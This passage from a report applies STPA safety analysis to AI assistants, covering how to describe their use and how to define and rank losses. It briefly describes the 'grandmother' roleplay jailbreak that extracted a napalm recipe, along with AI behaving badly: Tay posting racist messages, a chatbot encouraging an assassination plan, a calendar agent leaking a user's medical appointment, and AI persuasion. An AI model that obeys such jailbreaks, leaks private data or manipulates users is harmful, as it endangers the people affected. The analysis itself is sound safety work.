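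Anthropic reports quite different figures for its assistant, Claude. Its *Economic Index* report of September 2025 found that 36% of use was for coding, based on a million conversations. Part of the gap may come from the different categories and from counting conversations rather than messages, but it is too wide for a provider to use another company's figures to describe its own users. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) looked for emotional use in about 4.5 million conversations. It classed 2.9% as emotional or personal, and companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%.

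Dropping the uses with small shares would be a mistake. By July 2025, ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week, so a use with a 1.9% share accounted for roughly 340 million of them. If a much rarer kind of message, perhaps from someone in immediate danger, made up one in 100,000, there would still be 180,000 a week. A random sample of 10,000 messages would have about a 90% chance of containing none of them. A sample of a million would contain about ten, but a classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in a thousand would mix those ten with about a thousand false alarms.

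The frequency of a use also doesn't measure how much depends on the answer. One answer that gives the wrong dose of a drug may do more damage than a million mediocre birthday poems. A rare use therefore belongs in the description as soon as someone can explain how it could lead to a loss. Frequencies are more useful later, when the team decides what to work on first.

Samples have other gaps. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who gave their age as under 18 and people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. These exclusions are sensible for privacy, but they prevent the figures from showing how teenagers use the product. A new feature has no conversation logs to sample. Where logs exist, they end when the user stops typing, so they cannot show whether the parent gave the dose.

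An analyst can also classify uses by who is affected and what depends on the answer. This is the method that includes people who never use the product. Uses of the same assistant can differ widely in both respects.

| Use | Who is affected | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a birthday message | The user and a friend | Very little, and the user reads it first |
| Asking for a child's dose | The child | Health, possibly within the hour |
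| Comparing job applicants | Applicants who may never know | Someone's income |
| Talking every night about a bereavement | The user, and perhaps his family | His state of mind over months |
| Paying a bill through a connected account | The account holder and the payee | Money, before anyone notices an error |

The division works poorly when the stakes are hidden. Boine and Rolnick criticise the early AI Act for assuming that harm depends mostly on whether a system operates in a high-stakes setting. Their counterexamples include a man whose chatbot encouraged his plan to kill the Queen of England, and users who became depressed when Replika's maker removed the companion app's romantic behaviour. Casual conversation with a companion would have gone into a low-stakes row. Boine and Rolnick also describe harms that do not fit in any single row, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking across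 a population that relies on such tools.

The last method works backward from each loss to the uses that could lead to it. For the death of a child, these might include questions about doses, choking, safe sleep, and whether a fever needs a doctor. The team may find all of these even if the logs contain no examples, and it will also find uses that the provider has banned. If the loss is that someone fails to get help, the team would look for uses in which a refusal is dangerous.

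This method depends on a reasonably complete list of losses and on the analysts' imagination. To help, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest considering how a person might perform the same role badly or maliciously. An assistant may stand in for a pharmacist, a tutor, a secretary or a friend, and people already know much about how each of these can fail. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same reasoning to users. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it. Within a day of its release, hostile users had trained it to post racist messages. Analysts could have predicted this from how strangers treat newcomers online.

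Starting from the losses is probably the best of the four approaches to build on, because it directs effort toward the uses that matter to the analysis. The team can then use the samples to see which of the imagined uses occur and to find others that nobody imagined, and use the company's documents to find where its promises conflict with its assumptions. Dividing use by who is affected is a good check on the result, especially for finding groups the team has forgotten.

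### Why a usage policy does not bound use

A company's usage policy, which lists what customers may not do, is a control. It changes what people do only if they read and obey it, or if the provider enforces it. An analyst who treats the policy as a boundary and removes every prohibited use from the description has assumed that this control always works.

Boine and Rolnick give an example of how badly that assumption can fail. A user got ChatGPT to explain how to make napalm by asking it to play his late grandmother, a chemical engineer who used to describe the recipe to help him fall asleep. They say that OpenAI responded to such tricks with "hand patches", code that blocks a particular wording, and that users then found other wordings. Methods of blocking such requests have changed since 2023, but people still foreseeably ask for weapons recipes, so the analysis has to cover what happens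 when they do.

Some prohibited uses involve no bad intent. A 14-year-old may enter a false date of birth because her friends use the assistant for homework. Another user may ask about chest pain even though the terms say that the product does not give medical advice, and a flat refusal could leave that user worse off. If the team files both cases under "violations", it will probably look for ways to block them without asking what a safe response would be.

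People will attempt almost anything, so a description of every possible use would never end. The analyst can limit it to uses that there is a reason to expect. An attempt in the logs is reason enough, as is a report about a similar product, or a strong motive combined with a model that can do what the person wants. The analyst can leave out a use that nobody has a reason to attempt, or that the product cannot support, until that changes. This is close to the Commission's test of what is feasible and reasonably foreseeable, although the Commission applies its test to a legal classification.

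A usage policy still belongs in the description. Honest users can read it to learn what to expect, and it gives the provider grounds to suspend an account. The team can record each rule with the assumption that depends on it, such as that account holders are adults, and any evidence that people follow the rule.

### When to redo the description

Rismani and colleagues found a type of loss scenario in their AI cases that they consider unique to AI, in which retraining, updates or expanded use change what a system does and the existing safeguards and assumptions no longer fit. They point out that analysts have traditionally applied STPA to systems with fixed capabilities, where this seldom happens. An assistant may change several times a year, so the team should decide beforehand which changes will require revisiting the description of use.

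Memory is one such change. Without it, an analyst can often consider each conversation separately. Once an assistant can recall in June what a user wrote in March, people can use it as a diary or a confidant, and the system also keeps what they have said about relatives and colleagues. The team then has to describe relationships that last for months, and a sample of single conversations no longer represents them well.

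Letting an assistant make payments changes who has to act before a loss occurs. A user who has to book a recommended hotel herself has a chance to notice a wrong date, but an assistant that can pay can make the booking before she looks. Even if the descriptions of travel planning and shopping stay the same, the team needs to reconsider what depends on each of the assistant's answers.

Opening the product to a new age group undermines the assumptions about how people use it and the evidence for those assumptions. A provider that admits 13-year-olds cannot rely on figures from adults to predict what these younger users will ask or how much they will believe. It needs to consult people who know that age group, then look at early use under close supervision before treating the new description of use as settled.

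A change in use is easier to overlook when it comes from a more capable model, because the product may look the same. Users will try things that used to fail, and they may stop checking work that used to contain obvious mistakes. Lawyers learn to look up citations when a model invents a court case in every second brief, but they may miss an invented case if the model produces one only once in a thousand briefs. The use has then changed from drafting with review to drafting without it, although the provider has only improved the model.

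Changes outside the product can matter as much. A new advertising campaign may attract people with different needs, and a business customer may turn a general model into a tool for screening job applicants. According to the European Commission, a business that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose can take on the legal duties of a provider. The original provider should still revise its own description when it learns of the new use, because its model now affects people the description did not cover.

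Minor updates, such as a redesigned menu or a slightly faster model, usually don't call for this work because they leave the description intact. For each proposed change, the team can check whether it makes any sentence in the description false or gives any use a new way to lead to a loss. If it does either, the team should revise the affected entries before release. The team should also repeat the sampling on a schedule to catch gradual shifts, such as the growth in ChatGPT's non-work messages.

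## Choosing losses and deciding whose they are

After describing how people use the assistant, the team has to decide which outcomes to prevent. Leveson and Thomas note that management, government regulations or customers may define the losses. For a general assistant, each would supply only part of the list. Managers tend to think of the company first, regulations cover the harms lawmakers had in mind, and customers can't speak for people who never use the product. The team therefore has to work out many of the losses itself, starting from what people value.

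### Turning values into losses

The work has five stages.

1. List the direct stakeholders, who use or run the system, and the indirect ones, whom it affects in other ways.
2. Write down what each stakeholder values in connection with the system.
3. Invert each value into a loss, so that "privacy" becomes "leakage of private information".
4. Merge losses that amount to the same thing.
5. Rank the rest and decide which of them the analysis will address.

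*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies most of this procedure to a calendar agent, a program that uses a language model to resolve scheduling conflicts. The agent can list events, change them and send emails. In the paper's example, a user's new appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment. Nobody attacked the agent, and every tool worked as intended.

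The user is a direct stakeholder and may value privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other attendees are indirect stakeholders who may value timely communication, so another loss is a delay in hearing about changes. Doshi and colleagues then ask which behaviours could lead to each loss, decide which losses are important enough to address, and write two requirements. Notification emails must contain only the essential details of the event, with no private information unless the user authorises it. The agent must promptly notify all the other attendees whenever it changes an event.

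Both requirements apply to the same email, and they conflict. If privacy were the only value on the list, the safest agent would never send email. Doshi and colleagues mention a conservative policy that blocks email once the agent has listed the calendar's events. But the agent has to read the calendar to find a scheduling conflict, so under this policy it could never tell anyone that it had moved a meeting. The policy looks like a mistake only because the analysis included the other attendees.

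Doshi and colleagues have checked their rules in a formal model, where the agent could still reschedule events without leaking private data. They have not yet built the rules into a working agent. They chose a narrow agent because they think a general-purpose agent's wide scope makes precise safety requirements hard to write.

Two of the same researchers, Hong and Kästner, had already tried a much broader search with Christopher Timperley in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*. Their example is a chat assistant that recommends outdoor trails. With suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, they listed 20 stakeholders, including local businesses and the organisations that manage the trails. They derived 145 losses from these stakeholders' values and 1,159 hazards from the losses, then merged the hazards into 50. The model's analysis of all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than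 two dollars. The researchers say it produced hazards they would not otherwise have anticipated, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in hazardous conditions.

The trail example also shows how inverting values mechanically can go wrong. "Accuracy of information" becomes "inaccuracy of information", which describes the assistant's output and isn't yet anyone's loss. "Personalization" becomes "lack of personalization", which is nearly the same as the hazard that leads to it, that the system does not support customisation. To avoid this, the analyst can keep asking why the person values something until the answer is something they would mind losing for its own sake. A hiker wants accurate directions to get home safely and not waste the day, so the losses are injury and lost time.

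Asking this question also merges many items, since accurate, clear and up-to-date directions all protect the hiker from the same losses. A general assistant needs a lot of merging, because the PHASE guideline by Rismani and colleagues recommends four to six losses and no more than ten, and nobody could usefully rank 145. Leveson and Thomas add that a loss should not mention a component or a specific cause, such as "brake failure" or "human error". "A child dies because the filter missed a wrong dose" should therefore be shortened to "a child dies", which also covers deaths unrelated to the filter.

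### PHASE's three categories

Rismani and colleagues found three kinds of loss in their case studies. Safety-critical losses are the traditional ones, such as death, injury, and damage to property or the environment. Performance-related losses arise when a system falls short of expectations, or when somebody loses money or reputation. Sociotechnical losses are other harms to individuals and groups.

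| Category | Sepsis warning | Insulin dosing | Image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical | Life or health of premature babies | Life or health of the patient | None listed |
| Performance-related | Time; the physician's credibility | Efficiency; money | Efficiency; quality; reputation |
| Sociotechnical | Patient privacy | Quality of life, including comfort and autonomy | Creativity; diversity; accessibility |

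The categories are useful because a team that looked only for deaths and damage would have found nothing to analyse in the image generator. But a category does not indicate how bad a loss is. "Performance-related" could cover both a slow reply and a user's lost savings. The guideline's examples of performance-related losses include loss of venture capital and loss of user engagement. Counting lost engagement as a loss is particularly risky for an assistant that people confide in. If a widower who has talked to it every night starts seeing his friends again and stops logging in, he is probably better off, even though the company has lost engagement.

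Rismani and colleagues recommend identifying losses by drawing on existing taxonomies of harm, regulation, and research methods that involve the people affected. They argue that practitioners currently choose which harms to address based on company policies and ad hoc conversations among a few invited people. A taxonomy adds harms that others have documented. The guideline uses one by Shelby, Rismani and colleagues from 2023, which includes demeaning portrayals of social groups, unfair allocation of opportunities, and worse service for some people than for others. Regulation adds losses that a company is not allowed to drop just because its managers consider them minor. Consulting affected people can reveal losses that the company has overlooked and the literature does not cover.

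But consultation mainly helps the people who take part. The participants in the image-generator study were artists and people involved in developing the models, and losses of creativity and quality fit their concerns well. The hazard that a video spreads false or harmful content is linked only to loss of quality and loss of reputation. The study's list of losses has no entry for what viewers lose when they believe the video. A team analysing a general assistant therefore needs to consult people who never use it, or at least someone who can represent them.

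### Why a taxonomy cannot serve as the loss list

STPA has to keep outcomes and sources apart, so a team may not be able to copy a published taxonomy straight into its loss list. The generative AI profile of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, describes twelve risks, for example, and NIST explains that it labels each one by its outcome, its object or its source. That is reasonable in general guidance, but a loss list copied from the profile would mix outcomes with sources.

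Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, illustrates the difference with food. Death from food poisoning is a loss, and the sale of food containing pathogens is a hazard. A dirty machine in the factory would be a cause. An analyst can sort the risks in a taxonomy the same way, and one reasonable sorting of NIST's risks follows.

| NIST's entry | Best fit | What somebody could lose |
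|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information | Hazard | Lives |
| Confabulation (confident falsehoods) | Hazard | Health, money or whatever else depended on the answer |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Hazard | Life, safety or peace of mind |
| Data privacy | Loss | Control over personal information |
| Environmental impacts | Loss | Healthy ecosystems |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Mixed | A job, a loan or equal treatment |
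| Human-AI configuration (such as over-reliance) | Mostly cause | Depends on what the person does as a result |
| Information integrity | Hazard | True beliefs, and trust in sound evidence |
| Information security | Mixed | Data, money or a working service |
| Intellectual property | Mostly loss | A creator's income or control of the work |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Hazard | The dignity and safety of the person depicted |
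| Value chain and component integration | Cause | Nothing directly |

Some of these placements are debatable. A real person shown in a fake intimate image has arguably lost something as soon as the image exists. Harmful bias is mixed because NIST's definition includes unrepresentative training data (a cause), worse performance for some groups (a hazard) and discrimination (a loss). But only three of the twelve entries are mainly losses, so a team that copied the list as its losses would have mostly hazards and causes.

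Suppose the team copies "confabulation" into its list of losses. Every false sentence then counts as a loss, so a wrong dose for a child ranks equally with a wrong date for a battle. The team has to define hazards as whatever leads to a false sentence, such as poor training data, which shifts the analysis away from the people who act on the answer. The list entry also excludes harmful answers that are true, such as one that helps someone to kill himself.

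Several entries also need rewording before they can serve as hazards. NIST defines many of its risks as "eased" access or "lowered" barriers, which are comparisons with a world without the tool. A designer needs a state to prevent, such as "the assistant gives a user working instructions for a nerve agent". The taxonomy is still a good source of ideas for losses. For each entry, the team can ask who could lose what, add any missing loss, and keep the original entry for later work on hazards and causes.

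The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models makes part of this separation itself. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, one part of the code sets out the kinds of thing at risk: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being. An analyst can invert these into losses fairly directly. Another part specifies four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must always assess:

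- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation

These are closer to hazards, since each is a way people can come to harm. Even "loss of control" mostly describes a dangerous state, although Carlucci and colleagues count losing human control over a company's own infrastructure as a loss in itself.

The EU and NIST lists both include weapons and cyberattacks. NIST also covers privacy, copyright and the environment, which are not among the EU's four risks. It omits loss of control because it deliberately left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The EU list comes from the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", and not to AI systems such as a finished assistant. A provider that copied the four risks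 into its analysis would look for catastrophes and could miss harm to one person, such as a child who receives the wrong dose.

### The company's losses and the public's

Even a well-sorted list can leave out the people who are harmed. Carlucci and colleagues, whose coding agent works inside the company that develops it, take the developer and its executives as the stakeholders. They list six losses:

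- intellectual property or proprietary information
- integrity in following the company's ethical standards and safety policies
- reputation
- revenue or shareholder value
- regulatory compliance or legal standing
- human control over the company's infrastructure or code

They acknowledge that this appears to understate the stakes, but their worry that adding society's losses would make the findings too diffuse has some merit. Almost any serious failure at such a company could lead to deaths through a long enough chain of events, so an engineer who traces every hazard to "loss of life" learns little about which to fix first. Losing control of the code is much closer to the engineer's work, and the company has some chance of noticing when it happens.

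But considering only the company's losses does not solve that problem. All eight hazards in the study trace to loss of reputation, so an engineer can't use reputation to choose between them. Seven of the eight trace to at least four of the six losses.

The more serious objection is that the public's losses then appear only as the company's liability. If a user dies after following an assistant's advice, a list like this records a lawsuit, bad publicity and perhaps a fine. A death that nobody connects to the company causes none of these losses, and harm to people who are unlikely to sue counts for less. A company can protect its reputation by hiding a death as well as by preventing one, and the list gives no reason to prefer prevention. The entry for ethical standards and safety policies helps only if the company's policies already cover the harm.

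Engineers in other fields routinely put both kinds of loss on one list. The list in aircraft safety slides published by INCOSE, a professional society for systems engineers, begins with death or serious injury to passengers and people near the aircraft. It also includes property damage, the cost of delays, and profit lost through damage to the airline's reputation. Leveson (2019) also counts legal entanglements and harm to a business as losses, alongside deaths.

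For a consumer assistant, the better choice is one list that includes the public's losses and identifies who bears each of them. The PHASE guideline shows how easily an analyst can leave this out. Its worked example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The losses listed are justice, privacy, the reputation of the company that makes the program, and the judge's credibility. The list mentions the company and the judge but not the defendant, whose liberty is at stake. "A defendant spends longer in prison than he should" would be harder to overlook than "loss of justice". Similarly, *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025), which applies STPA to AI ethics and uses a tool for shortlisting job applicants as its case study, gives "loss of fairness" as an example of a loss. "An applicant unfairly misses an interview" would be more definite and would make clear who bears the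 loss.

The company's losses can stay on the list, since its staff and owners are stakeholders too. For each one, the team should ask what event would cause it and whether the list has a separate entry for the harm to other people in that event. Very broad losses, such as damage to democracy, may still lead to diffuse findings. The team can keep a broad loss if it can write at least one hazard that someone inside the provider could prevent. Otherwise, the loss belongs in the coarser analysis that several organisations carry out together.

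### Failure to help as a loss

Lists built from reports of harm tend to leave out people who needed help and did not get it. None of the twelve risks in NIST's generative AI profile covers this. NIST does mention studies in which people in distress reacted badly to unhelpful chatbot replies, and it says that experts who are too averse to generative AI may deprive themselves or others of its benefits.

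Safety engineers have long counted a failed mission as a loss, and such outcomes fit that category. In Thomas's example of a car, the losses include death, damage and "loss of mission (transportation)". A car that never leaves the garage avoids the first two but incurs the third. In Leveson and Thomas's list of sample hazards, the satellite that collects no data and the drone that does not complete its surveillance are linked only to loss of mission. Without that loss, neither hazard would be on the list.

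An assistant has no single mission, but the description of use shows what people need from it. For the parent with the feverish child, the loss is that the child goes without care she needs. A team can find more examples in a framework for regulators from SCSP, a US think tank, which pairs tables of harms with tables of benefits. Medical misdiagnosis, for instance, has a counterpart in wider access to medical care. The team can collect the harms and also invert the benefits, so that lack of access to medical care becomes a loss.

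A refusal can be a loss even if it leaves the parent no worse off than if the assistant did not exist, because STPA requires only that a stakeholder finds the outcome unacceptable. Engineers count a satellite that returns no data as a loss, even though astronomers know as much as they did before the launch. NIST points out that any notion of harm presumes a baseline, and in discussing bias it concentrates on cases where people end up worse off than they would be without any AI system. Most refusals would be harmless by that standard, but the baseline is doubtful, because a parent who relies on the assistant may have spent time on it that she would otherwise have spent calling a nurse.

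A company also has commercial reasons to answer as many questions as possible, and it could use this loss as an excuse for weak filters. That is a reason to define the loss by what the person needed and did not get, rather than as "loss of customer satisfaction", since flattery can also satisfy a customer. A refusal is not a loss if the person has no need that the provider should meet, as when someone asks for a nerve agent recipe.

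If a team leaves this loss out and lists only the injuries and deaths that bad answers cause, it will record only one kind of mistake, like the drug regulator in Leveson's example. It will record when the filter lets a dangerous answer through, but not when the filter blocks a sound answer, even if the user has explained that she is a nurse. Every requirement that follows will therefore make the filter stricter. Staff will count only the harmful answers that get through, and each new incident will be a reason to tighten the filter again.

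Wrongful refusals mainly harm people whose ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones, such as a nurse checking a lethal dose or a survivor describing abuse. If one medical question in 10,000 comes from someone planning harm, and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it refuses about a hundred honest people for every person planning harm it might stop. That may or may not be worth it, but this team's list of losses has no entry for wrongful refusals.

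Carlucci and colleagues come close to this problem. Their unsafe control actions include an agent that does not write code after a valid instruction, and an engineer who shuts down an agent that is working normally. None of their six losses covers work left undone, so they trace both actions to two hazards that fit poorly: safeguards that do not match the model's capabilities, and a task beyond what the model has been validated for. The constraint they derive from the first hazard requires safeguards to "match or exceed" the model's capabilities. A company whose safeguards stopped all useful work would satisfy that constraint, even though a mismatch could in principle include safeguards that are too strict.

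### Ranking losses and recording disagreement

After listing the losses, the team has to rank them. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, but a team at this stage seldom has likelihood estimates it can trust. Carlucci and colleagues considered estimating probabilities for loss of control but gave up the idea because they found no established way to break the path to such an event into measurable steps, and no past catastrophe from which to estimate a rate.

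The team can rank losses without estimating their likelihood, because the ranking concerns only how bad each loss would be if it happened. The team can compare losses in pairs and sort them into three or four tiers. Finer scores would suggest more precision than the judgements have. When comparing losses, the team might consider how severe each one is for the person who bears it, whether anyone can undo it, and how many people could suffer it at once. For example, a death belongs in the top tier and a wasted afternoon in the bottom one.

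Some published scoring schemes would mislead a team that used them to rank losses. SCSP rates each harm from 1 to 5 and lets users choose the weights, which avoids probabilities. But it gives physical injury a 5 when a system has few safeguards and a 1 when the safeguards are adequate, which is a way to judge a finished system. In a ranking of losses, this would move death to the bottom as soon as the filters looked good, and the team would have less reason to check whether they worked.

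Berger's guide for VTT adds a Risk Priority Number to STPA to identify the most critical results. Engineers usually calculate such numbers by multiplying ratings for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. A death rated 10, 1 and 3 scores 30, the same as a nuisance rated 3, 5 and 2. If a team later uses such a number, it should show the severity of the loss beside it.

A ranking shows the team where to look first, but it can't settle every conflict between losses. If preventing deaths always took priority over helping people, the assistant would have to refuse every medical question. Those refusals could also lead to deaths, since a parent who gets no answer may wait too long to go to hospital. The hazard of withholding needed help should therefore trace to loss of life as well as to failure to help.

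People will also disagree about what belongs on the list. Suppose an assistant gives excellent legal help in English and mediocre help in Welsh. Welsh speakers are better off than they would be without it, but worse off than their English-speaking neighbours. NIST acknowledges that people reach different conclusions about such disparities because they start from different baselines. More analysis will not resolve such a disagreement, so the team should record both positions, the reasons for each, who made the decision, and what would reopen it.

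Rismani and colleagues accept that an analyst's values affect the result, and suggest having several analysts, chosen to differ from one another, compare their lists of hazards and scenarios. A team could do the same for losses, as long as it keeps the separate rankings. If a disability group puts a loss in the top tier and the product team puts it in the bottom one, an average would place it in the middle, where neither group thinks it belongs. Somebody still has to choose a tier, but with the separate rankings on record, later readers can see whose view prevailed.

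## Defining informational and financial losses

The main question in defining an informational loss is whether a false belief is itself a loss or only a condition that leads to one. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant how long he has to contest an eviction notice. The law gives him ten days, but the assistant says thirty, and he believes it. The team has to decide whether the loss occurs when he believes the answer or only when the tenth day passes.

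### False beliefs as causes and as losses

STPA's vocabulary makes it more natural to treat a false belief as a cause than as a loss. In Thomas's account of the Mars lander, the software's false belief led to an unsafe command, and only the crash counts as the loss. *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025) describes a similar chain for tools that answer questions from a collection of documents. The user enters a query, the tool generates an output, the user acts or decides, and any harm comes after that.

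On this view, the tenant loses nothing if a friend corrects him on the fifth day. The team would therefore look for ways to catch the error in time as well as to prevent it. It could also rank errors by what depends on them, so that an error about an eviction deadline ranks above one about a library book's due date. The drawback is that the analysis leaves out a false belief if nobody acts on it or nobody can trace what people did because of it.

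The case for treating the belief as a loss is that people value the truth about some things for its own sake, and the method allows a loss for anything a stakeholder values. If an assistant falsely tells a woman that her late father was a thief, she may have been wronged even if she does nothing differently. The loss occurs as she reads the sentence, and a later correction can only shorten it. But if the team applies this rule everywhere, the library date becomes a loss too, and the team can count such losses only by asking people what they believe.

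If the boundary encloses the provider, the hazard has to be something about the product, for example that it states legal deadlines without establishing which country's law applies. The tenant's belief is outside the system, so it is part of the worst-case environment that connects this hazard to a loss, not a hazard itself.

The best rule is probably to treat false beliefs as causes of losses by default, and to list a separate loss for the few subjects where people mind being wrong for its own sake. Asking why someone values the truth usually shows which case applies. The tenant wants the right date so that he can keep his home, so the loss is the home. The woman wants to know who her father was simply to know it, so being wrong about that is itself the loss.

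### A planning tool with one kind of decision

An early example for language models is *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024), written at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It considers a question-answering tool for military planners. Commanders and their staffs issue directives in planning orders that can each exceed 100 pages, and the tool would save time by answering questions about the text.

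In Schulker's four-stage analysis, the loss is a "planning decision based on faulty info" and the hazard is a wrong answer from the system. Three components could produce the hazard: the embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can compare passages; the retrieval of relevant passages; and the language model's response. The constraints cover data curation, automated testing and how often to retrain.

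The loss in this example is a decision, which comes between a belief and the final outcome. A staff that plans around the wrong fuel figure has incurred the loss even if the operation succeeds by luck. This definition works reasonably well for a tool that serves one kind of decision, because the planners know the consequences of a bad plan and anyone can check an answer against the order itself.

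Schulker then lists 17 unsafe control actions. Some concern wrong content, such as a non-factual response or a failure to retrieve existing relevant records. Others concern answers that arrive too late or not at all, and one is that the human does not oversee the outputs. He compares the list with the kinds of measurement available for language models and finds that some are irrelevant to the losses. He also finds that the research literature does not help measure cyber and information security risks.

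The example's single loss, a planning decision based on faulty information, is too narrow to cover all the unsafe control actions listed. Two of them, the model providing information it is not meant to share and the system giving access to unauthorised people, do not lead to such a decision. A late answer may not either, since the planners could read the order themselves and lose only the time the tool was supposed to save.

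*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026), a later analysis from the same institute, defines losses differently. It examines a swarm of drones that guards the perimeter of a base, and lists four losses: life or injury, equipment or property, the mission of defending the base, and sensitive information. Each is something of value. Mistaken information is treated as a hazard instead, such as when the system falsely detects an intruder or misses a real one. This approach is easier to apply to a general assistant because it doesn't require the analyst to name the decision.

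### Wrong information when the decision is unknown

If a team copied Schulker's wording for a consumer assistant, the loss would become "a user's decision based on faulty information". That covers both choosing a film and choosing a cancer treatment. The provider seldom knows which decision an answer will inform, or whether the user will make one, and there is often no single document to check the answer against.

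The team can define losses by what people could lose, such as their health, their home, a legal right or a day's work, and cover users' decisions in the description of use. For example, the team only needs to know that some users ask about legal deadlines and that some of them will rely on the answer, not what a particular tenant will decide.

A harder problem is whether users will notice an error. Charnetzki and Pomales apply their method to a fictional business-intelligence tool and rate six hazard scenarios. They rate only one high for both technical risk and effect on the mission, the scenario in which poor output goes undetected. To assess it, they ask how users will decide whether an output is good enough. An organisation can ask its own analysts, who know their field. The tenant, however, asked because he did not know the answer, so he has little to check it against.

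People can also form false beliefs from what an answer leaves out. *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) examines a tool at the Aerospace Corporation that reads managers' weekly reports and flags risks affecting several customers. One hazard the paper lists is that the tool overlooks an important risk. An assistant can make a similar omission when it summarises a lease accurately but skips the clause that lets the landlord end it early.

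A loss can easily repeat its hazard. One of the losses Crombie and Byrne list is that the company fails to identify valid risks, which is almost the same event as the tool overlooking one. Another, that customers' needs go unmet, is more useful because it identifies who would care about the loss.

### Private information disclosed

Published analyses disagree about how to classify disclosure. Walsh and colleagues treat sensitive information as the thing lost and its release to an unauthorised party as a hazard. Crombie and Byrne similarly classify compromised customer data as a loss and the disclosure of confidential material as a hazard. Charnetzki and Pomales list a leak of sensitive information among the hazards of unacceptable output.

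The team should count the disclosure of a person's private information as a loss in itself once somebody has received the information. The tenant's false belief does him no harm if someone corrects it in time, but nobody can make an employer forget that an applicant has a serious illness. The applicant has lost control over who knows, whether or not the employer acts on the information. The hazard occurs earlier, when the product makes the information available to someone who should not have it.

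"Loss of sensitive information" is a poor entry for a consumer assistant because it does not specify whose information is lost. In a company, the phrase tends to mean the company's own secrets. Walsh and colleagues found that the order of a list of losses can depend on who writes it. In their exercise, a team of defenders and a team of attackers arrived at the same four losses, but the defenders put sensitive information last and the attackers put it first.

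When an assistant uses public information to find something out, the loss is better judged by how easily the user could have found it otherwise than by whether the information was secret. Suppose a man asks an assistant to find his former partner, and it combines a race result, a school newsletter and a photograph to work out where she lives. Each page was public, so a team that looked only for lost secrecy would conclude that she had lost nothing, even if he could not easily have found her without the assistant.

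### Manipulated beliefs

Manipulated beliefs are the main exception to treating belief as a cause of loss rather than a loss in itself. A person pushed into a political opinion can lose some of her ability to make up her own mind, even if she never regrets the opinion or does anything traceable because of it.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems are better than people, including experts, at changing minds. They ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

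The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to debating champions, and most could win prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems moved opinions further than any of these groups did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Lead of the AI systems, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen survey workers | 132 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
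| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write at about a debater's length and speed, which cut its checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

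Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

These numbers measure persuasion, which is not in itself a loss, since someone who changes her mind after hearing accurate facts has gained something. The systems were also instructed to persuade, so the results show what an assistant can do when directed, rather than what it does in ordinary use. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that whether people end up better or worse informed depends on what the AI replaces, since much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading. In their experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human groups, and others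 were far less so.

The team therefore needs to compare the user's opinion with the one she would have formed if she had accurate information and knew whose interests the assistant served. This comparison separates a user who was manipulated from one who learned something. An accurate but one-sided case would also count as manipulation if, for example, a lobbying group had paid for it and she did not know.

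In the same study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). A provider that waits for complaints would therefore miss most manipulation. To detect it, the provider would have to check the claims itself or run experiments that compare how much accurate and inaccurate versions of a conversation persuade people.

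### Damage to shared knowledge

Some informational losses are too small to matter to any one user but can matter when many people share the same false belief. Suppose an assistant tells two million people that a town's flood barrier failed in 2019 because of poor maintenance, when the inquiry found that the design was at fault. No reader is much worse off for believing it, but the town may vote to replace the maintenance contractor and keep the faulty design.

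Errors of this kind are worse when everyone receives the same one. People who consult different neighbours and newspapers make different mistakes, and they can discover some of them by comparing what they were told. If they all consult one assistant, their agreement is no longer a reason for confidence. This is a loss to the group, which has fewer independent ways to settle a question of fact.

There is little evidence about the size of this loss. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies could tilt public debate by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models. They also see reasons for doubt, including people's limited attention and the finding that exposure to a message often matters more than its persuasiveness. They add that AI could leave citizens better informed if its claims are accurate and people can absorb them.

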